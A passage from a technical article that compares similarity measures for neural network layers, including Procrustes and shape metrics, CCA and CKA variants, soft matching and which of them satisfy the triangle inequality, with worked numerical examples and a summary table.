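The second line uses the triangle inequality for $g$, with $MT_{XM}$ as the intermediate point. The third line removes $T_{XM}$ from both matrices in the last term, which is possible only because $T_{XM}$ preserves distances.

The angular version also relies on the angle between matrices obeying the triangle inequality before any alignment. To see that it does, split two unit-length matrices $X$ and $Y$ into a part along $M$ and a part perpendicular to it. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their angles from $M$, and $U$ and $V$ are the perpendicular directions, then

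$$\langle X,Y\rangle=\cos\alpha_1\cos\alpha_2+\langle U,V\rangle\sin\alpha_1\sin\alpha_2\ge\cos(\alpha_1+\alpha_2),$$

because $\langle U,V\rangle$ is at least $-1$. The angle between $X$ and $Y$ is therefore at most $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$.

In the worked example, the angular Procrustes distance is 53.1 degrees from $Z$ to $X$, 25.8 from $X$ to $W$ and 72.5 from $Z$ to $W$. The first two sum to 78.9, which is more than 72.5, so the triangle inequality holds. Using 1 minus the cosine instead of the arccosine would give 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, which violate the inequality because the first two sum to only 0.5.

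### Why the alignment cannot stretch

It might seem simpler to get linear invariance by letting $G$ contain every invertible linear map. These maps form a group, but they are not isometries. Matching $W=[3a,c]$ to $X$ then amounts to linear regression, which recovers $3a$, misses $b$ and leaves a gap of 2. (Strictly, invertible maps can only come as close as one likes to this fit.)

If we multiply $X$ by 10, the resulting layer $10X$ is equivalent to $X$, so the distance between them is zero. But matching $W$ to $10X$ leaves $10b$ unexplained, a gap of 20. This is ten times the total distance from $10X$ to $W$ through $X$, so the triangle inequality fails. Symmetry also fails, because matching $10X$ to $W$ misses only $c$, a gap of 2. Transforming both layers at once would be no better, because shrinking both towards zero closes any gap.

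Whitening solves the problem by moving the stretching into the feature map. Whitened versions of $X$ and $XA$ differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so an orthogonal alignment is enough to match them. Each whitened layer of width $n$ has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt n$, and for two layers of that width the angle is

$$\theta_0(X,Y)=\arccos\frac{\|Q_X^\top Q_Y\|_*}{\sqrt n\,\sqrt n}=\arccos\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}.$$

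The arccosine of mean CCA is therefore a metric. In the example, it is 0 degrees between $X$ and $Z$ and 60 degrees between $X$ and $W$.

When two layers differ in width, whitening each layer and then padding the narrower one with zeros keeps the metric property. However, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{n}\sqrt{n'}$, where $n'$ is the other layer's width, and the angle is no longer the arccosine of mean CCA. For example, the single-neuron layer $[a]$ is 45 degrees from $X$ because it lacks one of $X$'s directions, although the mean CCA between them is 1.

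The alternative is to reduce the wider layer to its main directions before whitening. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* that this can destroy the invariance, because a linear map can change which directions are the main ones. SVCCA has the same weakness.

### From Procrustes to CCA

Williams and colleagues connect the two ends of the family with partial whitening. For a centred layer whose neurons are not weighted sums of one another, the feature map is

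$$X^{\phi_\alpha}=X\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

followed by division by the Frobenius norm. It replaces each singular value $s$ with $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$ and leaves the directions alone. At $\alpha=1$ nothing changes, which gives the angular Procrustes distance. At $\alpha=0$ every singular value becomes 1, which gives the arccosine of mean CCA. Every value of $\alpha$ gives a metric on the transformed matrices, because the alignments are still orthogonal.

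In the worked example, the singular values 6 and 2 become $1+5\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. $Z$ has the larger value where $X$ has the smaller one, while $W$ shares only the larger, so

$$\cos\theta_\alpha(X,Z)=\frac{2(1+5\alpha)(1+\alpha)}{(1+5\alpha)^2+(1+\alpha)^2},\qquad
\cos\theta_\alpha(X,W)=\frac{(1+5\alpha)^2}{(1+5\alpha)^2+(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

$W$ is the closer match when $1+5\alpha > 2(1+\alpha)$, that is, when $\alpha > 1/3$. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with the activations in all three layers multiplied by 10.

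| $\alpha$ | $X$ and $Z$ | $X$ and $W$ | $X$ and $Z$, times 10 | $X$ and $W$, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 60° | 0° | 60° |
| 1/3 | 36.9° | 36.9° | 50.9° | 27.4° |
| 1/2 | 43.6° | 32.3° | 52.0° | 26.6° |
| 1 | 53.1° | 25.8° | 53.1° | 25.8° |

The change of scale makes no difference at $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, but it does in between. The singular values are now 60 and 20, which become $1+59\alpha$ and $1+19\alpha$, and the preferred match switches at $\alpha=1/21$ instead of $1/3$. The formula adds a matrix that grows with the activations to a whitened one that does not, so larger activations shift the balance towards Procrustes. The meaning of a given $\alpha$ therefore depends on the activation scale.

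This also produces odd results. At $\alpha=1/2$, the angle between $X$ and $[6.5a,\,2.5b]$ is exactly zero, while the angle between $X$ and $2X$ is about 2 degrees.

The switch also depends on the number of inputs. Recording every input twice multiplies all the singular values by $\sqrt2$ and moves the switch from 0.33 to 0.26, even though the layers haven't changed. Lange and colleagues divide $X^\top X$ by the number of inputs before taking the inverse square root, which removes the effect of repeating inputs but not of scale. In their version, multiplying the activations by 10 moves the switch from $\alpha=1/2$ to $1/11$.

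The supplement to the 2021 paper contains another formula, also with $\alpha$ running from CCA at 0 to Procrustes at 1:

$$X^{\phi}=X\big((1-\alpha)X^\top X+\alpha I\big)^{-1/2}.$$

This is the whitening step of canonical ridge, with $\kappa=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. In the example, the switch now occurs at $\alpha\approx0.96$, and multiplying the activations by 10 raises it to 0.9995. Larger activations make this formula behave more like CCA, the opposite of their effect on the main formula, so reporting only "$\alpha=0.5$" does not fully specify the distance. Dividing each layer by its Frobenius norm before partial whitening would remove the dependence on scale, and the main formula would then switch at about 0.76 in this example.

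The two formulas also differ in how they handle directions with almost no variance. Williams and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ above zero because real layers often have such directions, which make whitening unstable. However, the main formula still maps a singular value near zero to a value near $1-\alpha$. For the nearly identical layers $[3a,\,0.01b]$ and $[3a,\,0.01c]$, it gives an angle of about 43 degrees at $\alpha=0.1$. The supplement's formula gives about 5 degrees, so it is better for suppressing noise.

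### Matching individual neurons

Restricting $G$ to reorderings gives the strictest member of the family. The distance is the smallest value of $\|X-YP\|_F$ over all permutation matrices $P$, and each neuron has to match one neuron in the other layer. On $Z$ and $W$ this gives the same distances from $X$ as Procrustes, because no rotation improves on the original order. The difference appears when a rotation mixes the neurons. Turning $X$ by 45 degrees gives

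$$\Big[\frac{3a+b}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{b-3a}{\sqrt2}\Big],$$

which is at Procrustes distance 0 from $X$ but at permutation distance 4.8.

Finding the best ordering of the neurons is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Trying every ordering is impossible for realistic layers, since 64 neurons have more than $10^{89}$ orderings.

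One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams remove this restriction by letting neurons match in fractions. They picture one layer's neurons as warehouses that share one unit of goods equally, and the other layer's neurons as warehouses that must each receive an equal share. The cost of moving goods between two neurons is the squared distance between their response patterns $x_i$ and $y_j$. For layers with $n$ and $n'$ neurons, the soft matching distance is

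$$d_{\mathrm{soft}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Every row of $P$ adds up to $1/n$ and every column to $1/n'$. Mathematicians know this as a Wasserstein distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For layers of equal width, the best plan moves each neuron's whole share to a single partner, and the result is the permutation distance divided by $\sqrt n$.

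Soft matching compares the proportions of neurons with each response pattern in two layers, not the number of neurons. The four-neuron layer $[3a,b,3a,b]$ is therefore at distance zero from $X$. The layer $[3a]$ is at a squared distance of 20 from $X$, because half of the mass in $X$ has to move from $b$ to $3a$. The squared Procrustes distance between $X$ and $[3a]$ is only 4.

A wide layer would look similar to almost any other layer under the simpler approach of matching every neuron in one layer to its most similar neuron in the other and averaging the correlations. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-neuron layers that have nothing in common and a six-neuron layer that contains both sets. The simple score is 1 between each small layer and the large one, and 0 between the two small layers. The corresponding soft matching score between each small layer and the large one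 is 0.5, because half of the large layer's neurons have no counterpart in the small layer.

Khosla and Williams used the soft matching score to test whether the axes of activation space are arbitrary. They took layers from two trained image classifiers, gradually rotated one layer towards a random orientation, and recomputed the score as they went. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. It also fell when the networks had different designs or were trained on different image sets. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no systematic difference, so this is good evidence that neurons resemble those of other networks more than chance would predict. It doesn't contradict the earlier evidence against one-to-one matching, since neurons can be partly alike without being copies. Khosla and Williams suggest that the original axes are special because the nonlinear function acts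 on each neuron separately.

A strict measure can also separate hypotheses that a permissive one cannot. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression from the networks to the scans gave similar rankings across three visual pathways of the brain. Soft matching gave higher scores to the pathway associated with object recognition, and ranked convolutional networks above Transformers there. Many neuroscientists would expect this result, but that is weak evidence that the measure is right. Each unit in a brain scan also combines the activity of many neurons, so the comparison did not match neurons one to one.

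### Convolutional layers

If Procrustes alignment treats every position in every channel of a convolutional layer as a separate neuron, an orthogonal transformation can scramble the positions. A layer that preserves the image's layout then counts as equivalent to one with its pixels shuffled. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits.

The convolutional metric restricts alignments to one orthogonal transformation of the channels, the same at every position, combined with a wrap-around shift of the whole grid. Such shifts only reorder positions, so the combined transformations are isometries and form a group, which means the first proposition applies. Shifting the whole pattern across the grid doesn't change the distance, but rearranging its parts does.

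Finding the best shift is slow because it requires solving a Procrustes problem for each possible shift. In the trained networks that Williams and colleagues examined, the best shifts were usually close to zero, so they recommend leaving shifts out of large studies. The calculation is then ordinary Procrustes alignment on the flattened matrix with one column per channel. For the earlier example of 64 channels on a 16 by 16 grid, the alignment step decomposes a 64 by 64 matrix instead of a 16,384 by 16,384 one. The number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so it falls by a factor of about 17 million for this step.

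This makes sense only if the positions in the two layers correspond. When the layers had grids of different sizes, Williams and colleagues enlarged the smaller grid by interpolation before searching over shifts. The result then depends partly on how the interpolation fills in the missing responses.

### Random inputs and noisy layers

An activation matrix records a layer's responses to a finite set of inputs, but researchers usually want to compare two layers over all the inputs they might receive. Williams and colleagues therefore treat a layer's response to a randomly drawn input as a random vector, and replace the inner product of two matrices with the expected dot product of two responses, $\mathbb E[x^\top y]$. This quantity obeys the same rules as an ordinary inner product, so the proof still works. For $m$ inputs drawn independently, the matrix inner product divided by $m$ estimates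 this expectation, so a distance computed from a sample estimates the distance over the whole population of inputs.

Some layers also respond differently each time they receive the same input. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, causes this, as does noise in the brain. Williams and colleagues say their framework extends readily to such layers but leave the details to future work.

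If the noise is independent from one run to the next, the extension has the awkward consequence that a noisy layer is not at distance zero from an independent copy of itself. Suppose every activation in $X$ carries independent noise with variance 1. Over the four inputs, the expected squared distance between two runs of the same layer is then 16, twice the squared distance of 8 between noiseless $X$ and $W$.

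Averaging repeated runs reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues averaged mouse brain recordings over ten showings of the same film clip, which would cut the 16 in the example to 1.6. But averaging also removes any real difference in noise. Two layers with the same average responses would look identical even if one were so noisy that later layers could hardly use its output.

### A network as a path

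If the measure used to compare layers is a true distance, each layer can be treated as a point in a space and a network as a path from its input to its output. Lange and colleagues developed this picture for several measures, including shape metrics. Their path starts at the raw pixels, passes through the hidden layers and is meant to end near the correct labels, which they write as a matrix with one column per class.

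To define a point halfway between two layers, a metric must also make the distance between any two points equal the length of the shortest path between them. A score of 0 for equivalent layers and 1 for all others is a metric, but under it no layer is halfway between two others. With the angular shape metric, Lange and colleagues find the shortest path by aligning the two layers and moving along the arc that joins them on the sphere of unit-size matrices. In the worked example with $\alpha=1$, the point halfway between $X$ and $W$ has the shape of $[3a,\,(b+c)/2]$ and is 12.9 degrees from each.

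The angle between the steps into and out of a layer measures how sharply the path turns there, with 180 degrees meaning that the path is straight. On the path from $Z$ through $X$ to $W$, the angle at $X$ is about 133 degrees.

Lange and colleagues measured such paths in residual networks and plain convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images. Their main results use the arccosine of linear CKA, which is also a metric, but they repeated the basic analysis with shape metrics on fully whitened layers. Under every metric they tried, the paths were indirect and jagged, with successive steps mostly at angles of about 90 degrees. Under the CKA-based distance, a block of layers moved about 17 degrees sideways for every 6 degrees of progress towards the labels. Deeper networks took smaller steps, and wider networks strayed less than narrow ones of the same depth.

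Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the paths, but the angles began slightly above 90 degrees and moved closer to it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so angles near 90 degrees are not surprising in themselves. But they point out that this does not explain why training brings the angles closer to 90 degrees.

The indirect routes don't necessarily mean that the networks compute inefficiently. A single layer has too few adjustable weights to move in every direction the space allows, so the direct route may be unavailable. The distance may also be a poor measure of computational effort. With full whitening, for example, a layer that applies an invertible linear map covers no distance, however useful the map is to later layers. A measure of effort would probably also have to be asymmetric, because undoing a computation can be much harder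 than performing it.

### Curved representations

The metrics described so far align layers with linear transformations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these may miss important nonlinear structure. Their framework allows a nonlinear feature map before the alignment, for example through kernel CCA, which replaces the dot products between inputs with a nonlinear similarity function. They note that researchers have hardly investigated whether such extensions are useful.

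*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) proposes a more radical alternative, metric similarity analysis, which compares only distances measured along the surface that the activations form. Suppose the inputs form a smooth two-dimensional sheet. One network may keep the sheet flat in activation space, while another rolls it up like a Swiss roll. The two representations differ greatly under Procrustes distance and CKA, because rolling changes the straight-line distances between points, but distances along the sheet remain the same.

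It works with small movements of the input. At each point $p$ on the sheet, a matrix $J(p)$ records how fast each neuron's activation changes as the input moves along each coordinate. The matrix $G(p)=J(p)^\top J(p)$ then gives the lengths and angles of small steps as they appear in the hidden layer. To compare two networks with matrices $G$ and $G'$, the method solves $Gv=\lambda G'v$. The solutions $\lambda$ are the squared factors by which the first network stretches steps relative to the second, and the local distance is

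$$1-\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Averaging this over the sheet gives the distance between the layers. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotations and overall scaling. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

Applying the method to the worked example requires more information than the activation matrices contain. Suppose the kind of object and the time of day were continuous quantities $u$ and $v$, the neurons of $X$ computed $3u$ and $v$, and those of $Z$ computed $u$ and $3v$. Then $G$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal for $X$, and 1 and 9 for $Z$, so the values of $\lambda$ are 9 and 1/9. The distance is 0.89 at every point. The method gives no definite answer for $W$, because the four recorded responses to the pattern $c$ don't determine how that neuron behaves between them.

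Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested the method on small networks that sort points on a square into classes. Networks that start with small random weights tend to learn new features of the data, while those that start with large weights can solve the task with hardly any change to their hidden layer. The hidden layers of the two kinds were almost identical by the Procrustes measure, but by the new method they were much less similar than those of same-kind networks trained from different random starts. Plots of the internal distances showed that the feature-learning networks had concentrated the inputs around the class centres.

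Procrustes clearly misses a known difference in how networks learn here. But the inputs had only two dimensions, and the experimenters knew the sheet exactly. With photographs, the sheet is unknown and has many more dimensions, so the method has to work on small slices of it, such as blends of a few chosen images. It also needs access to the network's function, or a model fitted to densely sampled responses, whereas Procrustes needs only the two activation matrices.

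Ignoring how the sheet is folded also hides differences that can matter to the next layer, which starts from weighted sums of the activations. One such sum can separate the two ends of a flat sheet. Once the sheet is rolled up, the ends may lie on neighbouring turns with other parts of the sheet around them, and there may be no single weighted sum that separates them. Metric similarity analysis would still rate the two layers as identical.

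## Which of these measures are true distances

Procrustes distance and the other shape metrics satisfy all three metric conditions, because minimising a distance over a group of isometries always gives a metric. The other scores are similarities, which researchers usually turn into distances by subtracting them from 1. Morcos and colleagues did this for SVCCA and PWCCA, and Ding and colleagues did it for mean CCA and linear CKA. None of these distances is a metric, but some are much easier to turn into one than others.

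### One minus a cosine

One minus mean CCA violates the triangle inequality. For example, three layers with one neuron each, $[a]$, $[\sqrt3a+b]$ and $[a+\sqrt3b]$, can have neurons that point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in the plane of $a$ and $b$. Each pair of layers has one canonical correlation, the cosine of the angle between their neurons. Neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.866 and a distance of $1-0.866=0.134$. The first and last layers have a correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5, which is greater than the total distance of 0.268 through the middle layer.

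For small angles, $1-\cos\theta$ grows roughly with the square of $\theta$, so halving the angle reduces the distance to about a quarter. Replacing the two 30-degree steps with six 10-degree steps lowers the total to 0.09. A chain of layers, each nearly identical to the next, can therefore connect two very different layers with almost no total distance.

Taking the arccosine gives 30, 30 and 60 degrees, so the detour is now exactly as long as the direct route. Williams and colleagues used whitening to show that the arccosine of mean CCA is a metric for all layers of equal width. Taking the square root of $1-\cos\theta$ also gives a metric, because $1-\cos\theta$ is half the squared straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle $\theta$ on a sphere of radius 1.

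For any two lengths $s$ and $t$, $(s+t)^2\le2(s^2+t^2)$, so the squared distance between two layers is never more than twice the sum of their squared distances to a third layer. One minus mean squared CCA also violates the triangle inequality. In this example, its two steps are 0.25 each, but the direct distance is 0.75. The same two repairs work.

### Layers of different widths

The arccosine no longer helps when the widths differ. Mean CCA divides by the width of the narrower layer, so $[a]$ has a score of 1 with both $[a,b]$ and $[a,c]$. Its arccosine distance from each is therefore zero, but the distance between $[a,b]$ and $[a,c]$ is 60 degrees, which violates the triangle inequality. No other function of mean CCA can fix this, because it would also have to turn a score of 1 into zero distance and a score of 0.5 into a positive distance.

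Mathematicians face the same difficulty with subspaces. The usual Grassmann distance, the square root of the sum of squared principal angles, applies to subspaces of equal dimension. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) extends it by measuring the distance from a point to a set. For a line and a plane, this is the distance from the plane to the nearest plane containing the line. The planes of $X$ and $W$ both contain $a$, so both are at distance zero from $[a]$. This is a sensible way to measure containment, but it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality across different dimensions.

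Padding the whitened layers with zeros gives a metric. $[a]$ is then 45 degrees from both $[a,b]$ and $[a,c]$, so the path between them through $[a]$ is 90 degrees, longer than the direct 60. Reducing every layer to the same number of main directions also gives a metric, provided that number stays fixed for the whole study. Reducing the wider layer separately for each pair would let the triangle inequality fail again.

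SVCCA can fail in this way even when all layers have the same number of neurons, because its threshold may keep different numbers of directions. At the usual 99 per cent threshold, SVCCA keeps only $a$ from the layer $[10a,b]$, but keeps both directions of $X=[3a,b]$ and $W=[3a,c]$. The SVCCA score is 1 between $[10a,b]$ and each of the others, but 0.5 between $X$ and $W$. Keeping a fixed number of directions and taking the arccosine removes the violation, but layers that differ only in the discarded directions then count as equivalent.

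### Scores that depend on the order

PWCCA and linear regression are not symmetric, because PWCCA takes its weights from one layer and regression predicts one layer from the other. Averaging the scores from both orders makes each measure symmetric but does not make it a metric.

The triangle inequality implies that two layers at distance zero must be equally far from every third layer. $X$ and $Z=[a,3b]$ have a PWCCA score of 1 in both orders, so their distance is zero. But the averaged score with $W$ is 0.75 for $X$ and 0.5 for $Z$, so $Z$ is farther from $W$ than $X$ is. This violates the triangle inequality, whichever decreasing function turns the scores into distances. Averaged regression scores have the same problem, with 0.9 between $X$ and $W$ but 0.5 between $Z$ and $W$.

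Under both measures, variances affect the score of an imperfect match but not whether two layers match perfectly. A metric must have the same invariance in both cases, so neither measure is a metric.

### Procrustes distance and its square

Procrustes distance is a metric, but its square is not, because the square can violate the triangle inequality. In the worked example, the squared distances after normalisation are 0.8 between $X$ and $Z$, 0.2 between $X$ and $W$, and 1.4 between $Z$ and $W$. The first two sum to 1.0, which is less than the third. The unsquared distances are 0.89, 0.45 and 1.18, and they satisfy the inequality.

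Papers report both the squared and unsquared versions, often under the same name. Ding and colleagues use the square and warn that their "distances" may not satisfy the triangle inequality. Bhattarai and colleagues define the distance without a square, then switch to the squared closed form to handle unequal widths. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), which compares how language models represent numbers in different tasks, reports a "Procrustes disparity" $M^2$. In its usual statistical form, $M^2$ equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angular Procrustes distance. For $X$, $Z$ and $W$, this gives 0.64, 0.19 and 0.91, which also violates the triangle inequality because $0.64 + 0.19 < 0.91$.

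Converting the distance back into a similarity can also make the result depend on the order of the layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses $1-d(X,Y)/\|Y\|_F$, which divides by the norm of only one layer. The distance between $X$ and $2X$ is $\|X\|_F$, so their similarity is 0 if we divide by the norm of $X$ and 0.5 if we divide by the norm of $2X$.

### Repairing linear CKA

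One minus linear CKA also violates the triangle inequality. It is 0.89 between $Z$ and $W$, which is more than the sum of the 0.78 between $X$ and $Z$ and the 0.01 between $X$ and $W$.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of dot products, so its arccosine is that angle, which Williams and colleagues point out is a metric. The angles in the example are 77.3, 9.0 and 83.7 degrees. Taking the arccosine works for layers of any width, because every table has one row and one column per input, regardless of the number of neurons.

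In 2021, Shahbazi and colleagues proposed a different repair, which treats the tables as positive-definite matrices and computes $\sqrt{\sum_i\log^2\lambda_i}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_X^{-1}K_Y$. This requires invertible tables, but the table of $X$ is not invertible because it has four rows and only two non-zero eigenvalues. When Lange and colleagues used this metric, they replaced the dot products with a nonlinear similarity function and added a regularisation term.

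The arccosine of CKA and the angular Procrustes distance both have shortest paths, but the paths pass through different layers. Under CKA, the layer halfway between $X$ and $W$ is $[3a,\,b/\sqrt2,\,c/\sqrt2]$, which needs three neurons. Under Procrustes, it is the two-neuron layer $[3a,\,(b+c)/2]$. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses the angular Procrustes distance partly because it allows each input's representation to be followed along a path, which metrics derived from CKA do not allow.

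### The verdicts

| Measure | Transformations ignored | Metric? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − mean CCA | Invertible linear | No | Arccosine or square root, for equal widths |
| 1 − mean squared CCA | Invertible linear | No | Arccosine or square root, for equal widths |
| 1 − SVCCA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | No | Fixed number of directions, then arccosine |
| 1 − PWCCA | Permutation and isotropic scaling of the layer that supplies the weights; invertible linear for the other | No, not symmetric | None from the score alone |
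| 1 − regression $R^2$ | Orthogonal and isotropic scaling of the predicted layer; invertible linear for the other | No, not symmetric | None from the score alone |
| 1 − linear CKA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | No | Arccosine or square root, for any widths |
| Procrustes distance | Orthogonal | Yes | |
| Normalised or angular Procrustes distance | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | Yes | |
| Squared Procrustes distance | Same as the unsquared version | No | Square root |
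| Angular shape metric with full whitening | Invertible linear | Yes, with padding for unequal widths | |
| Permutation distance | Permutation | Yes | |

All rows assume centred layers. Klabunde and colleagues reach the same conclusions for the measures in their survey, but only for layers of equal width. They list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons, although reordering them does not change the sum that defines its weights.

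### Violations in real data

Williams and colleagues checked whether $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angular Procrustes distance, violates the triangle inequality in two large collections. The first contained recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during a two-minute film clip, each reduced to 100 main directions. The second contained 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of about 424,000 network designs.

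At least one violation occurred for 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions, or 1.5 per cent. For the first layer of the classifiers, violations occurred for 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs, or about 10 per cent. The paper describes the tested score as a version of mean CCA, but with no whitening it is half the squared normalised Procrustes distance. The counts therefore apply directly to papers that report squared Procrustes distances, but do not show how often ordinary mean CCA fails.

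Williams and colleagues had expected violations to be more common in large collections of similar networks, because the arccosine is nearly straight for cosines near 0 and strongly curved near 1. The classifiers are such a collection, and their first layer has the same design in every network. But the two rates are not directly comparable. A pair counts as a violation if the path through any third member is shorter than the direct distance, and there are 46 possible third members among the brain regions but 1,998 among the classifiers.

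A violation also requires the third layer to lie roughly between the other two. In a triangle whose sides are the three unsquared distances, the squared distances violate the triangle inequality exactly when the angle at the third layer is greater than 90 degrees, so three layers that are about equally far apart never violate it.

Measures based on rank correlation can also violate the requirements for a true distance. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, often by the rank correlation of their entries. With this method, Williams and colleagues found violations for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions.

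### Effects on clustering

Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the most similar groups and records the merges as a tree. Williams and colleagues built one tree of brain regions from $1-\cos\theta$ and another from $\theta$ itself. The two trees were 85.1 per cent similar by a standard measure of agreement.

Violations of the triangle inequality may not be the main cause of the difference between the two trees. Williams and colleagues used Ward's method, which depends on the size of the distances as well as their order. Taking the arccosine changes the relative sizes of all the distances, including those in triples that never violated the inequality. Clustering methods that use only the order of the distances would have produced the same groups from both scores. The comparison also cannot show which tree is closer to the brain's real organisation.

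A metric offers guarantees for some clustering methods. A score without these guarantees may still find well-separated groups, as PWCCA did with the five clusters of networks that Morcos and colleagues reported. The risk of grouping dissimilar layers is greater with PWCCA, or with mean CCA on layers of different widths, because two dissimilar layers can both be at distance zero from a third. For squared Procrustes distance and $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, the distance between two layers is at most twice the sum of their distances to any third layer, which limits the error at each step.

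### Nearest neighbours

The layer most similar to a given one can be found by comparing it with every candidate and choosing the one with the smallest dissimilarity. The measure does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality for this to work.

Fast search methods use the triangle inequality to skip candidates. Suppose a search for the nearest neighbour of $Z$ has already found a layer at a squared normalised distance of 1.0, and the squared distances from $W$ to $Z$ and $X$ are 1.4 and 0.2. If the search applied the inequality to squared distances, it would calculate that $X$ is at least $1.4-0.2=1.2$ from $Z$ and skip it. The squared distance from $X$ to $Z$ is actually 0.8, so the search would miss the better match. With unsquared distances, the lower bound is 0.74 and the best distance so far is 1.0, so the search would check $X$ and find it.

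Skipping candidates saves little computation for the few dozen layers of two ordinary networks, but it saves more for large collections. Williams and colleagues compared every pair of their 2,000 classifiers, about two million pairs per layer. Their experiments on this collection took 260 core-years, including pilot runs and some unpublished experiments.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proves that its measures satisfy the metric conditions, and cites nearest-neighbour retrieval and clustering as reasons for doing so. It converts its scores to distances by subtracting them from 1, without needing an arccosine.

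### Placing networks in ordinary space

Many statistical methods, including regression, need each network as a list of coordinates rather than a table of pairwise distances. Williams and colleagues obtained coordinates with multidimensional scaling, which positions one point per network so that the straight-line distances between points approximate the angular Procrustes distances.

About 20 coordinates were enough for a good approximation. With enough coordinates, 95 per cent of the distances were off by at most about 5 per cent for the brain regions and 10 per cent for the classifiers. Two coordinates, a common choice for plots, distorted the distances badly. Williams and colleagues plotted the brain regions by first finding 20 coordinates and then plotting the two main directions of the result.

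They used the coordinates of the classifiers to predict accuracy on test images. Even the first layer's coordinates predicted accuracy moderately well for networks held out from the fit. This surprised them, because differences in that layer could come only from training signals sent back by later layers. They also predicted each brain region's position in an anatomical hierarchy, after excluding two regions with extreme scores. With 20 coordinates and only 29 regions, a flexible regression can fit well by chance, so the result for the classifiers is more convincing.

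Being a metric does not guarantee that such an embedding will work. Distances on a curved surface can satisfy the triangle inequality and still not fit into flat space without distortion, so the low distortion is an empirical finding about these two collections. Linear CKA has an exact embedding. If we divide each layer's table of dot products by its Frobenius norm and use its entries as coordinates, the straight-line distance between two layers is $\sqrt{2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}}$.

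### Ranking candidates for one layer

The metric property does not matter for deciding whether $Z$ or $W$ is closer to $X$. Taking an arccosine, a square or a square root changes the values but not which layer ranks as closer. A study that uses linear CKA to find the best match for each layer therefore finds the same matches whether or not it converts CKA into a true distance.

Angles and cosines rank individual pairs of layers in the same order, but their averages can disagree about which of two groups of networks is more similar. Suppose two pairs of layers in one group have angles of 0 and 60 degrees, and both pairs in another group have angles of 35 degrees. The first group is more similar by average angle (30 degrees against 35), but the second is more similar by average cosine (0.82 against 0.75).

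## How many inputs the measures need

All the measures are computed from a finite sample of inputs. If the sample is too small, unrelated layers look similar, especially when the layers are wide.

### The width theorem

Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures invariant to invertible linear maps generally cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Let $s(X,M)$ be a score that compares layers $X$ and $M$ and satisfies $s(XA,M)=s(X,M)$ for every invertible $A$. If layers $X$ and $Y$ each have $m$ inputs and $n\ge m$ neurons, and $m$ of the neurons in each layer are linearly independent, then $s(X,M)=s(Y,M)$ for every $M$.

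The proof constructs a map from one layer to the other. The $m$ rows of $X$ are independent vectors in $n$ dimensions, so we can add $n-m$ further rows $K_X$ to complete an invertible square matrix. Doing the same for $Y$ gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}X\\K_X\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}Y\\K_Y\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}X\\K_X\end{pmatrix}A=\begin{pmatrix}Y\\K_Y\end{pmatrix}.$$

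$A$ is a product of invertible matrices, so it is invertible too. The top $m$ rows of the equation read $XA=Y$, and therefore $s(X,M)=s(XA,M)=s(Y,M)$.

Centring lowers the limit by one, because the rows of a centred matrix add up to zero and so at most $m-1$ of them are independent. The same construction works for the first $m-1$ rows, and the last row then matches because it is minus the sum of the others. With four inputs, the limit is three neurons. A layer with three columns of random numbers will almost certainly span the same space as $[a,b,c]$ after centring, so its mean CCA with $X$ is 1.

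The theorem requires invariance on only one side, so it also applies to the predicting layer in linear regression. Any layer with $m-1$ independent neurons predicts every other layer perfectly on the same inputs, even if it has learned nothing.

Real layers can reach this limit. The convolutional layer described earlier has 16,384 columns when flattened to one row per image, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, and they find it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more examples than were used to train the network.

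The theorem does not apply to Procrustes distance or linear CKA, because rotations preserve the distances between inputs, and two very wide layers can still arrange the inputs differently. However, small samples can still affect both measures.

### Overlap below the limit

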